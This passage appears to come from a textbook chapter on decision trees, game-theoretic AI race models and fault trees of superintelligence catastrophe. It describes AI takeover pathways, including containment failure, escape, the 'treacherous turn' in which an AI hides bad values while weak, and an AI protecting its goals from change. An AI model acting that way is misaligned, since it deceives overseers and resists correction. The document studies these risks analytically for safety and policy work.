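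When probabilities are given as ranges, solving a tree from its ends can give a different answer from choosing a complete plan at the start. The two methods agree in the launch-or-wait tree, because the later choice is to launch either way, but a small change to the tree can make them differ. Suppose that in ten years developers will be able to build only one of two new designs, A or B, with equal probability. One design carries a 5% risk and the other 30%. The probability that A is the safer one is between 0.2 and 0.8, whichever design developers can build. They can also fall back on an older design, C, with a risk of exactly 20%. For people alive at that time, C is worth 1,120 years.

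A decision maker who follows the cautious rule and works backward first considers the case where A is the available design. A is worth between 1,050 and 1,260 years, depending on the probability that it is the safer design. Its worst case is below C's 1,120 years, so C is better. The same reasoning applies if B is available, so backward induction leads to C in either case.

But the complete plan of launching whichever new design is available has a 50% chance of launching the safer one, whatever the probability that A is safer. The plan is therefore worth exactly 1,155 years, which is more than C is worth. The backward calculation doesn't show this because it uses the worst case for A on one branch and the worst case for B on the other, and the two can't both be true. This problem doesn't arise with a single probability, because the average over a whole plan is then always the average of its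 branches.

If the decision maker adopts the better plan and A turns out to be the available design ten years later, A's worst case is 1,050 again, and the cautious rule now favours abandoning the plan for C. Huntley (2011), in *Sequential Decision Making For Choice Functions On Gambles*, calls a solution method subtree perfect if it gives the same choices within any part of a tree as it would if that part stood alone. Maximising expected value with exact probabilities is subtree perfect. Huntley shows that none of the usual rules for choosing with sets of probabilities is subtree perfect in every tree, although some are in special cases.

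Philosophers disagree about whether this is a defect, and some defend sticking to a plan that one would not choose afresh. Huntley also studies a form of backward induction that carries whole plans back through the tree and discards the unacceptable ones at each stage. He finds the conditions under which this gives the same answer as choosing among complete plans. An analyst who replaces the numbers in a tree for AI development with ranges has to say which rule they will use to choose among the options, and whether the decision maker can commit to a plan.

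### Ceilings and deadlines

A regulator can avoid choosing a single probability by asking for a guarantee that holds across the whole range. The economist Li Gan takes this approach in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which considers two promises a government might make about the pace of AI development. It could promise a ceiling on the chance of catastrophe in any month and a deadline for reaching each new level of capability. Whether the government can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured in these terms.

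Gan's model follows one developer as it divides a growing supply of computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The numbers are based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not on statistical estimates. At full speed, the developer takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% probability of catastrophe along the way. The deadline allows 12 months more than that.

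Without protection, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. If research is as productive as the scenario assumes, this would take 17.2 months with all computing power devoted to safety. Only 30 months are available, so the two promises are incompatible if research is less than 57% as productive as assumed. This limit holds for any policy, and real policies need higher productivity because they have to leave some computing power for development.

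Gan proposes doing safety research first and then repeating the original development path. This works because the supply of computing power keeps growing. If it quadruples in a year, a developer that starts a year late can follow the same path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and most of the rest can go to safety. The research productivity that the policy requires is at most 21% above the theoretical minimum for keeping both promises. At the lowest productivity for which the guarantee holds, one version of the policy leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe. Under that version, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, and all of the value in the first two years.

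Gan's condition for whether another month of delay is worthwhile is closely related to Binder's and Bostrom's. The main difference is that Gan reports danger and lost services separately instead of converting one into the other. This avoids the dispute over values that dominates the replies to Bostrom, but it leaves the regulator to decide whether an 8% risk is acceptable. Stronger evidence about safety research would reduce the loss to customers. If the regulator knew that research was as productive as the scenario assumes, 7.5 months of learning would be enough, and customers would lose only 4.1% of the five-year value. The 12-month deadline represents the developer's lead over a rival, but the model doesn't include the rival's choices.

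## A sequential game between two AI developers

A decision tree becomes a game when a rival also makes choices. Each square belongs to one player, and each end of the tree has a value for every player. Backward induction works as before, except that the player at each square takes the branch with the highest value for them.

*Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) gives the standard definitions. A strategy is a plan for every square a player might reach, including those they don't expect to reach. A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing their strategy while the others keep theirs. It is a subgame perfect equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, which is any part of the tree that could be a game of its own. When the players see all earlier moves, backward induction finds the subgame perfect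 equilibrium.

### Careful or fast

Suppose developer A decides whether to build its next system carefully or fast, and developer B sees the decision before making its own. The winner of the race gets a prize worth 100, and each developer loses 100 if there is a catastrophe. All the numbers are invented.

| Choices | Risk of catastrophe | Who gets the prize otherwise | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
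| Both careful | 5% | Even odds | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| A careful, B fast | 20% | B, 80% of the time | −4 | 44 |
| A fast, B careful | 20% | A, 80% of the time | 44 | −4 |
| Both fast | 35% | Even odds | −2.5 | −2.5 |

The 44, for instance, is 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 for the prize, less 0.2 × 100 for the catastrophe.

B moves last, so the calculation starts with B's choice. If A has been careful, B gets 44 by going fast and 42.5 by being careful. If A has gone fast, B gets −2.5 by going fast and −4 by being careful. B therefore goes fast in either case, so A can expect −4 from being careful and −2.5 from going fast. Both go fast, although each would be 45 better off if both were careful. B could promise to be careful if A is, but the promise isn't credible because B would gain 1.5 by breaking it. An enforceable fine of 2 for going fast when the other developer is careful would make B keep the promise.

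If the estimated risk of catastrophe when only one developer goes fast rises from 20% to 21%, going fast against a careful rival is worth 42.2, slightly less than the 42.5 from being careful. B will therefore be careful if A is. A expects this, so both are careful. Raising one estimate by one percentage point thus reduces the predicted risk of catastrophe from 35% to 5%.

| Risk if only one goes fast | B's reply if A is careful | B's reply if A goes fast | Outcome | Risk of catastrophe |
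|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | Fast | Careful | Only A goes fast | 18% |
| 20% | Fast | Fast | Both go fast | 35% |
| 21% | Careful | Fast | Both are careful | 5% |

Both developers go fast only if this risk is between 18.75% and 20.83%. Nobody could estimate the danger of an unbuilt AI system that precisely. The example is deliberately close to a threshold, but the difficulty is more general. When a single decision maker is close to a threshold, the two options are worth nearly the same, so choosing the wrong one matters little. In a game, one player can be nearly indifferent between two options that have very different consequences for the other. B gains only 1.5 by going fast when A is careful, but A loses 46.5 as a result.

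The 21% version also shows why the order of moves matters. If B could convince A that it would go fast whatever A did, A's best reply would be to go fast too, and both going fast is a Nash equilibrium. It isn't subgame perfect, because B would not go fast after seeing A being careful. If the developers had to choose at the same time, B couldn't see A's choice first, and either both going fast or both being careful would be an equilibrium.

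### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and later work on AI races builds on it. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

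The teams choose at the same time, so the solution is a Nash equilibrium with no backward induction. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

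*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if this is above 1. Working through the formulas for all three information cases with μ = 2 gives the following risks of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

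The model's best-known result is that information makes the race more dangerous. A team that learns that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut safety that an uninformed team lacks. The race is always safest when teams have no information, though the order of the other two cases can reverse when both enmity and μ are low. But the information covers only the teams' capabilities. Teams cannot observe how careful a rival is being and respond to it, as the developers in the 21% example could, and that ability kept both of them careful.

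### When a larger catastrophe doesn't deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of a shared catastrophe may have no effect on when rivals deploy. Two states are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is worth *V* and is aligned with probability π. A misaligned AGI costs both states *D*, whoever deployed it. The first to deploy, the leader, pays an investment cost *I*, and the follower gets a share *S* of the benefits, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The payoffs are

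Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better when *V* exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π), regardless of *D*. But deploying has a positive expected value only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π). Tan calls the gap between these thresholds the "suicide region", where states deploy even though they expect a net loss.

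As an invented example, let π be 0.8, *S* 0, *I* 10 and *D* 100. The thresholds are then 12.5 and 37.5. If *V* is 30, the leader expects −6 and the follower −20, so each state would rather lead than follow. Doubling *D* raises the upper threshold to 62.5 but leaves the lower one at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the region between them without making either state delay.

Both states would do better still if neither deployed, since that would be worth 0 to each. Backward induction shows when this outcome is unstable. Suppose *V* is rising and π is fixed. Once *V* passes 37.5, either state would gain by deploying and leave the other with −20. Each would therefore accept a small loss to deploy just before that point. Expecting this, the other would deploy slightly earlier, and so on back to 12.5. This does not happen if *V* will never reach 37.5, or if safety research raises π quickly enough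 that following later is better than leading now. Tan does let π rise with time spent on research, but he compares leader and follower at a single moment, which leaves out the benefit of waiting. He also treats the rival's acceleration as the default rather than something a state could deter.

The risk cancels out only if it is the same whoever deploys. In the careful-or-fast example it isn't, because a developer that goes fast adds to the danger, and a catastrophe in which each side lost more than 110 would make both careful. In Tan's extension, fear of catastrophe can instead encourage deployment. If a state believes its AGI would be safer than its rival's, leading gains it an extra *D* × (π of its own system − π of the rival's), so a state that fears catastrophe more has a stronger reason to deploy first. With 80% and 70% in the example, this gain is 10, which covers the whole investment,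 so the state would deploy an AGI with no economic value just to keep its rival from going first.

Tan proposes making the leader liable for unsafe deployment or guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize. In the example, a planner who counted both states' losses would wait until *V* reached 62.5. Either a liability of 200 or a 40% share for the loser would make the states wait that long. Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin, and presents the liability result as a direction for policy. He also draws today's race inside the suicide region, though he acknowledges that *D* and π cannot be observed in practice.

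### Seeing a rival stop

In Tan's model, each state has one irreversible move, and its rivals cannot respond to it. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each advance at a steady pace until choosing to stop for good. Only advancing the frontier risks disaster, and firms keep earning from what they have already built. Eventually the technology reaches a point where a firm racing alone would choose to stop. If one firm stops there, the other sees it and stops too, so either firm can end the race. By backward induction, both firms have stopped by that point in every subgame perfect equilibrium.

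Some AI executives describe their position in similar terms. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal. If they meant it, their firms are playing a game closer to the 21% version of the careful-or-fast game than to the 20% version.

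The result depends on quick detection and on trust. If a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, both racing until disaster can become an equilibrium. In the paper's numerical example, this requires an average delay more than 15 times the average time to disaster. Trust is the tighter constraint in that example. If each firm thinks there is less than about a 5% chance that its rival is rational, and that an irrational rival would never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster, however fast the detection. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can do harm, because it gives each firm a reason to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped.

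A second model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) allows firms to slow down, pause and resume. Safety advances at its own steady rate, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of it. When the risk is low, firms can't sustain keeping pace with safety, since either would gain by racing. When the risk is high, racing regardless of what the rival does is no longer an equilibrium. In between, racing and keeping pace with safety are both equilibria, and the model doesn't determine which will occur.

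Greater danger therefore favours restraint in this model but not in Tan's, because here a leading firm that pauses lets safety catch up and so lowers its own risk. If a firm's profits grow by 2% for each 1% of its own progress and fall by 1% for each 1% of its rival's, the danger level above which racing disappears is twice the level below which pacing disappears. The outcome is undetermined across the wide range between them.

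Secrecy matters most in that middle range. If firms keep new models internal before deploying them, a firm can build a lead before its rival notices, so pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. If the risk is high enough, pacing can survive any lag. This is compatible with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information is dangerous, because their finding concerns knowing how strong a rival is, which can be a reason to cut corners, whereas knowing what a rival is doing lets a firm reward restraint.

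### Signalling between states

A state might attack a rival before the rival finishes building an AI that the state fears. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince an adversary that it would not use powerful AI to destroy the adversary's sovereignty. In their model, state A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but state B doesn't. A sends a signal, and B either attacks or waits. If B waits, A gains overwhelming power and decides whether to use it.

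Each side loses *c* in a war. If A uses its power, B loses a larger amount, *V*_B, and A gains *V*_D if it is aggressive and nothing if it is restrained. Peace is worth 0 to both. Without any signal, B should attack if the probability that A is aggressive is above *c*/*V*_B. If B would lose 20 from war and 100 from domination, the threshold is 20%. This is the hardest case because B is certain that A will gain the power. If B thought this only 50% likely, it could tolerate up to a 40% chance that A was aggressive. Patell and Guest accordingly find reassurance much more feasible when adversaries are uncertain about what AI will make possible.

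In the model, A can't demonstrate good intentions by spending money up front. An aggressive A gains more from avoiding war than a restrained A does, because it expects to dominate later, so any price high enough to deter it from sending the signal would also deter a restrained A.

A penalty that A incurs only if it uses its power can prevent an attack by B. By backward induction, an aggressive A holds back if the penalty is at least *V*_D, and B then has no reason to attack. Both types of A accept the penalty, so B learns nothing about A's intentions, but it no longer needs to know them. It is hard to find a penalty that large. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to. One of the paper's more speculative ideas is to house American AI chips in a country that the United States has little control over. The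 United States could use the chips remotely but would lose them if it broke its word.

A change of government could also make a restrained A aggressive before it gains the power to dominate. The paper finds that B should then wait only if the probability that A turns aggressive is at most *c*/*V*_B, which is again 20% in the example. This limit does not apply if the penalty still outweighs what the new leaders would gain from domination, because they will then hold back too.

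### Do people reason back from the end?

These models assume that players work out one another's best replies, and most assume that everyone knows that everyone else does so. Real decision makers may not reason this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how 338 people recruited online behaved in a race. In each round, two participants each chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Whoever was further ahead at the end won a prize of 100, but could lose everything with a probability that rose with their share of unsafe choices. The maximum probability was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

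The researchers also worked out the equilibria of a simplified version with four strategies. At a maximum risk of 60%, players in equilibrium are unsafe in every round. At 90%, they start safe and copy each other, so they are safe in every round. The participants, however, often chose unsafe development in all three groups, and the planned comparison found no significant difference between 60% and 90%. This gives some reason to doubt predictions that depend on whether a risk is above or below a threshold, such as the prediction in the careful-or-fast game.

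A rival's previous move predicted behaviour better. For participants who had last played safe and were level in the race, a rival's unsafe move nearly doubled the odds that they would play unsafe next. Being ahead generally made participants play more safely, although this depended on their own previous move. Their attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, did not significantly predict their behaviour. Fernández Domingos and Han note that such copying is also common in experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it.

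The experiment does not directly test backward induction, because participants chose simultaneously and the race ended at random after the fifth round, so there was no known last move to reason back from. The risk fell only on the winner instead of on everybody, and the findings about rivals and race position came from exploratory analysis. A few hundred online volunteers may also behave differently from a company's board and its advisers, some of which may soon be AI systems. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading language models followed more extreme policies than people did in the same race.

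An analyst who doubts that B will reason like a game theorist can still use the tree by replacing B's square with a circle and assigning a probability that B will be careful if A is. In the 20% version of the game, assuming that B would always go fast if A did, being careful rather than fast lowers A's payoff by 1.5 if B goes fast anyway and raises it by 45 if B is careful too. A should then be careful if the probability that B would follow is above about 3%. Under strict backward induction that probability is zero, so A should go fast.

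## A fault tree of superintelligence catastrophe

A fault tree starts with one unwanted event and works down to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Unlike a decision tree, it contains no choices and need not follow the order in which things happen. Engineers use fault trees for systems such as nuclear power stations, which seldom fail as a whole but have parts whose failure rates can be measured. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses a fault tree, without any failure rates to measure, for a superintelligence that seizes control from humanity.

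### AND and OR gates

Below each event in a fault tree is a gate that joins it to its causes. With an AND gate, the event happens only if every cause below it happens. With an OR gate, any one of them is enough. If the causes are independent and have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the probability of the event is

AND: *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

OR: 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

The OR formula is 1 minus the chance that none of the causes happens. Three causes at 50% each give 12.5% under an AND gate and 87.5% under an OR gate.

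Assuming independence is risky even for well-understood machines. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency cooling systems, whose cables ran close together. If each system had a 10% chance of failing when needed, the AND formula would put the chance of losing all five at one in 100,000. A shared cause like the fire makes the true probability much higher. Under an OR gate, a shared cause makes the true probability lower than the formula gives, because failures that happen together leave more occasions with no failure.

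### Six conditions for a catastrophe

Barrett and Baum consider one kind of scenario, in which humans build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software, and its successors become superintelligent in a process called takeoff. The superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination, and uses it to cause a global catastrophe. In the model, losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe.

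The top event therefore requires both that a superintelligence has a decisive advantage and that it acts unsafely. Each of these requires three conditions. All the gates at this level are AND gates, so preventing any one of the six conditions prevents the catastrophe.

| Condition | Main branches below it |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible | None |
| Humans create a seed AI | A new design, a whole brain emulation, or another type |
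| Containment fails | Limits on takeoff fail; containment of the finished superintelligence fails |
| Human attempts to make its goals safe fail | Attempts using mathematical proof, attempts using training during takeoff, other attempts |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | None |
| Nothing deters it from acting unsafely | None |

The new designs include an AI with roughly human-level general ability, one that specialises in AI research but is below human level at most other things, and one partly modelled on the brain. Whole brain emulation requires successfully scanning a brain, turning the scan into a digital representation, and running it. The tree has an AND gate for these three steps underneath an OR gate for the types of seed AI.

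Takeoff can be hard, meaning too fast for people to intervene, or soft. Either can come from more hardware, faster hardware or better software. A finished superintelligence gets free if its developers never tried to contain it or if it escapes. Barrett and Baum are inconsistent about the gate that joins these two parts of containment. They write that containment fails if *either* part fails, then restate this as needing both a takeoff and an escape. The second version must be right, since a superintelligence that stays contained has no decisive advantage. If each part had an independent 30% chance of failing, containment would have a 51% chance of failing under the first version and 9% under the second.

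The fault tree covers human attempts to make the AI's goals safe in the most detail. Each of the three kinds of attempt can fail in five ways: nobody makes the attempt, the theory is wrong, the implementation is faulty, an adversary interferes, or something else happens. Each failure can occur before or during takeoff, so this branch has 30 events at the bottom.

Barrett and Baum lay out the structure of the fault tree but don't estimate probabilities. They treat every event as either true or false because they judged many of the probabilities too uncertain to quantify without much more research.

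### Interventions and undecided gates

Barrett and Baum use the choice nodes of an influence diagram to add five possible interventions to the tree: boards that review risky research, support for safety research, enhancement of human abilities, confinement of the AI, and enforcement by other AIs. Most of the arrows from these nodes run to individual events at the bottom of the tree, because an intervention may affect some events more than others. For example, a review board might work well on brain-inspired AI if building it requires a large dedicated project, but badly on AI that emerges from networks already in wide use.

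The diagram also makes it easier to see where the conditions depend on one another. Human enhancement appears only under soft takeoff, because even enhanced people could not keep up with a hard one. Training an AI's goals during takeoff also requires a soft takeoff, so takeoff speed affects both containment and goal safety. Suppose hard and soft takeoffs are equally likely, and each of these two safeguards fails 90% of the time in a hard takeoff and 30% of the time in a soft one. Each then fails 60% of the time overall, and the AND formula gives a 36% chance that both fail, but the correct figure is 45%. A Bayesian network could represent this dependence by adding a variable for takeoff speed.

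A harder problem is that nobody knows whether some of the gates should be AND gates or OR gates. Barrett and Baum list four kinds of measure that developers could build into a seed AI: safe goals, stable goals, openness to training, and other measures. They also include measures that people take during takeoff. If any one measure would be enough for safety, safety fails only when all of them fail, which is an AND gate. If every measure is necessary, one failure is enough, which is an OR gate. Barrett and Baum label both gates "AND/OR?" and suggest giving a probability to each combination.

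The choice of gate can matter more than any of the numbers. Suppose each of the four built-in measures has a 30% chance of failing, and so do the measures during takeoff, all independently:

| What safe goals require | Chance that human attempts fail |
|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 0.2% |
| All four built-in measures, or measures during takeoff | 23% |
| Any built-in measure, and measures during takeoff | 31% |
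| All five | 83% |

No plausible refinement of the 30% would narrow this range much. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the same difficulty across the field, where researchers dispute the structure of catastrophic scenarios and the values of the key parameters, and have few methods for assigning probabilities to them.

### Locating a disagreement

In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) added numbers to the top of the tree. They matched three arguments from a published dispute between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel to three of the six conditions.

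On containment, Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak, because it knows people would otherwise correct it, and turns against them once it is strong. Goertzel thinks sustained deception is too hard for an AI below human level, so its bad values will show before it learns to hide them. They also disagree about how hard it is to give an AI safe goals. Bostrom argues that simple goals, such as calculating digits of pi, are easier to build than anything like human values. Goertzel draws on the researcher Kaj Sotala's reply that human values are harder to learn than most concepts, but AI systems are getting better at learning complicated things.

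The third argument is about whether an AI with unsafe goals would change them for the better. Bostrom expects it to protect its goals, since its future self will be more likely to achieve them if it still has them. Goertzel suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds may converge on the same values, such as joy, growth and choice.

| Condition | Probability on Bostrom's view | Probability on Goertzel's view | Weight given to Bostrom's view |
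|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Humans fail to make the goals safe | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| The AI fails to make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| All three | 0.51 | 0.10 | |

Baum and colleagues inferred these probabilities from Bostrom's and Goertzel's writings and chose the weights according to how convincing they found each argument. With those weights the probability of catastrophe is 25%, and with equal weights it is 26%.

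The two views differ by a factor of five, which is the product of 1.2 for containment, 2.25 for human attempts at safe goals and 1.9 for the AI's own goals. On these figures, the disagreement over the treacherous turn, which affects containment, matters least. Baum and colleagues gave Bostrom's side of it a weight of only 0.1, partly because the AI of 2017 could recognise faces but was far from able to outwit people by lying. That reason is weaker now, but raising the weight to 0.9 would only increase the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 29%. Reversing the weights on whether an AI would improve its own goals would lower it from 25% to 15%. The treacherous turn has a small effect because Baum and colleagues assumed a gap of ten percentage points on containment, on the grounds that noticing bad values is only one part of containing an AI. Someone who thinks containment depends mostly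 on noticing them in time would set a wider gap.

The method of averaging also affects the result. Baum and colleagues average the two views at each condition and then multiply, which assumes that being right about one condition is unrelated to being right about the others. If instead one of the two men is right about every condition, and it is equally likely to be either of them, the probability is the average of 51% and 10%, or about 31% rather than 26%.

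Baum and colleagues have low confidence in all these figures. For convenience, they treat the other three conditions as certain, although they think the creation of a seed AI is far from guaranteed, and they conclude that 25% is probably too high. They also acknowledge that both experts could be wrong and that other positions could put the probability almost anywhere between 0 and 1. The tree is more useful here for showing which disagreement to work on than for estimating the overall probability.

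The tree can also help in deciding how strictly to confine an AI. Bostrom has favoured isolating the scientists on a single international project, while Goertzel argues that an AI in contact with many people is less likely to go astray. Baum and colleagues place this disagreement in the tree too. Strict confinement makes an escape less likely, but it may also make human values harder for the AI to learn. Because the tree multiplies the two probabilities, confinement that cuts the chance of containment failure by a fifth is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of unsafe goals by less than a quarter (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). The other four conditions don't affect this comparison, as long as confinement leaves them unchanged. Baum and colleagues do not estimate either effect, but they suggest that giving the confined AI a large record of human decisions and moral reflection might avoid the trade-off.

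### The effect of a missing path

An omission from a fault tree can bias the result up or down, depending on the gate. A missing condition under an AND gate makes the estimated probability of the top event too high, which is why Baum and colleagues consider their 25% an overestimate, while a missing path under an OR gate makes it too low. If an analyst knows of three independent paths to catastrophe, each with a probability of 5%, their combined probability is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. An overlooked fourth independent path with a probability of 10% would raise the true figure to 22.8%, and more careful work on the first three would not reveal the error.

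The 2017 calculation appears to have an omission of this kind. It counts a catastrophe only if humans fail to make the goals safe and the AI then also fails to correct them. But Baum and colleagues themselves point out that convergence could also lead an AI with good values to adopt bad ones. If all superintelligent minds ended up with the same values, their starting values would make no difference. The chance of unsafe goals on Goertzel's view would then be 50%, not 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, and his probability of catastrophe would rise from 10% to 25%.

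Barrett and Baum guard against omissions with catch-all branches, such as "other seed AI" and "other failure". These help only if whoever fills in the tree gives them enough probability.

### Why a car will not start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people do this with a more familiar problem, a car that fails to start. They asked college students to divide 100 such failures among the main branches of a fault tree. Some students saw the full tree, which had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Others saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. The instructions warned that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

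If the students had allowed for what was missing, they would have added to "all other problems" the share that people with the full tree gave to the removed branches. The experimenters repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Participants | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | |
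| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

People moved most of the probability of the removed branches to the branches they could still see. For instance, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43% among students whose shortened tree included it. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. This second result is more worrying for a tree of AI catastrophe, because analysts usually want to know the total probability.

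Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. That seems a little harsh, because with the same three branches removed, the mechanics moved 41% of the missing probability to "all other problems" and the students only 16%. The groups of mechanics were small, though. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later reported similarly that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully. It is hard to say who would have comparable expertise in superintelligence.

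The "correct" shares in the table come from other people's answers about the full tree, not from a count of real breakdowns, so the experiment shows that people's answers are inconsistent but not which tree gave more accurate ones. It also doesn't settle why people adjust too little. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: people don't think of the missing causes, they are unsure which causes belong under which branch, and they trust whoever drew the tree to have included what matters. Asking experts to list further causes before they give any numbers would help if the first explanation is right, but not necessarily if either of the others is.

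An analyst might cover the overlooked 10% path in the earlier example with a catch-all branch, but give that branch only 30% of the probability it deserved, as the first group of students did. The total would then be 16.8% instead of 22.8%, which is only a little better than the 14.3% estimated without the branch.

Large official studies have had related problems. The American government's 1975 study of reactor safety cost millions of dollars and could draw on working reactors, but a review committee concluded that the study's error ranges were certainly too narrow and could not say by how much.

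### Does more detail help?

Baum and colleagues argue that estimates built up from detailed models are generally more reliable, and that at this early stage more detail is better. The car experiment gives this some support, since people forget what a tree leaves out. But Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches. An analyst who divides one path into six and leaves another whole may therefore change the result without adding information.

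Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, predicts more generally that dividing a description into its parts raises the probability people give it. *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) reports a similar effect, in which breaking down the description of a journey increased people's estimates of its carbon dioxide emissions.

Other experiments have found no effect, or the opposite one. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues varied the examples they used. Naming typical examples of a category did not change its judged probability, and naming atypical ones lowered it. People judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" less likely than death from disease, although the two descriptions mean the same thing. Atypical examples seem to draw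 attention away from common ones. Tomlinson replicated the result but found signs that participants may have misread the question, perhaps thinking it was mainly about the examples.

If Sloman and colleagues are right, the examples in the 2016 tree could lower an estimate today. People asked how likely humans are to create a seed AI might give a lower figure if they were shown whole brain emulation and brain-inspired designs as the main routes than if they were shown no routes. Under support theory, the same list should raise the figure. The experiments behind these accounts can't show which figure would be more accurate, because they compare people's judgements under different descriptions and not with outcomes. An analyst can at least measure the effect by giving different groups of experts differently divided versions of the same tree. If their totals differ widely, the estimates depend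 heavily on how the tree is divided.

### Paths the 2016 tree lacks

The most prominent AI systems since 2016 have been large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can carry out a wide range of tasks. Barrett and Baum's tree has no branch for them, so they would fall under "other AGI" or "other novel design". The usual way of making these models safe also falls into a catch-all branch. Developers train them before release on examples and ratings from people, which is neither mathematical proof nor training during takeoff. Barrett and Baum knew of no prominent attempts at safety outside those two groups. The tree therefore covers the route AI development took only with catch-all branches, the kind to which the students and mechanics gave too little weight.

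Baum (2024) has since studied this route separately in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*. He judged that the models of the time appeared to fall well short of what taking over the world may require, and that future models might too, because of fundamental limits in deep learning, the method behind them. He still saw some risk from future models, since experts disagreed about deep learning and existing models had already shown surprising abilities. He recommended monitoring AI systems for the characteristics a takeover would need, and governing AI more strictly if those characteristics appeared. His judgement of existing models covers those of mid-2024, and later progress makes it a poor guide to present ones. He also left for later research systems that combine language models with other components, which include many of today's AI agents.

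Some other paths do not fit under any catch-all, because the tree requires a seed AI and a takeover by the superintelligence itself. People could use a capable AI to carry out a cyberattack or a biological attack, even if the AI had no unsafe goals. Even without a sudden takeoff, companies and governments could hand over so many decisions to ordinary AI systems that they could no longer take back control. AI that speeds up research by human teams but never improves itself unaided is a borderline case. It resembles a soft takeoff, but there may be no single moment when anyone creates a seed AI.

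Including these paths would require a new OR gate above the present top event and a wider definition of catastrophe. If the existing tree gave a probability of 25% and the other paths together added an independent 10% chance, the total would be 32.5%. Touzet and colleagues note that published scenarios still tend to cover one domain at a time, such as cyberattacks or biological threats.

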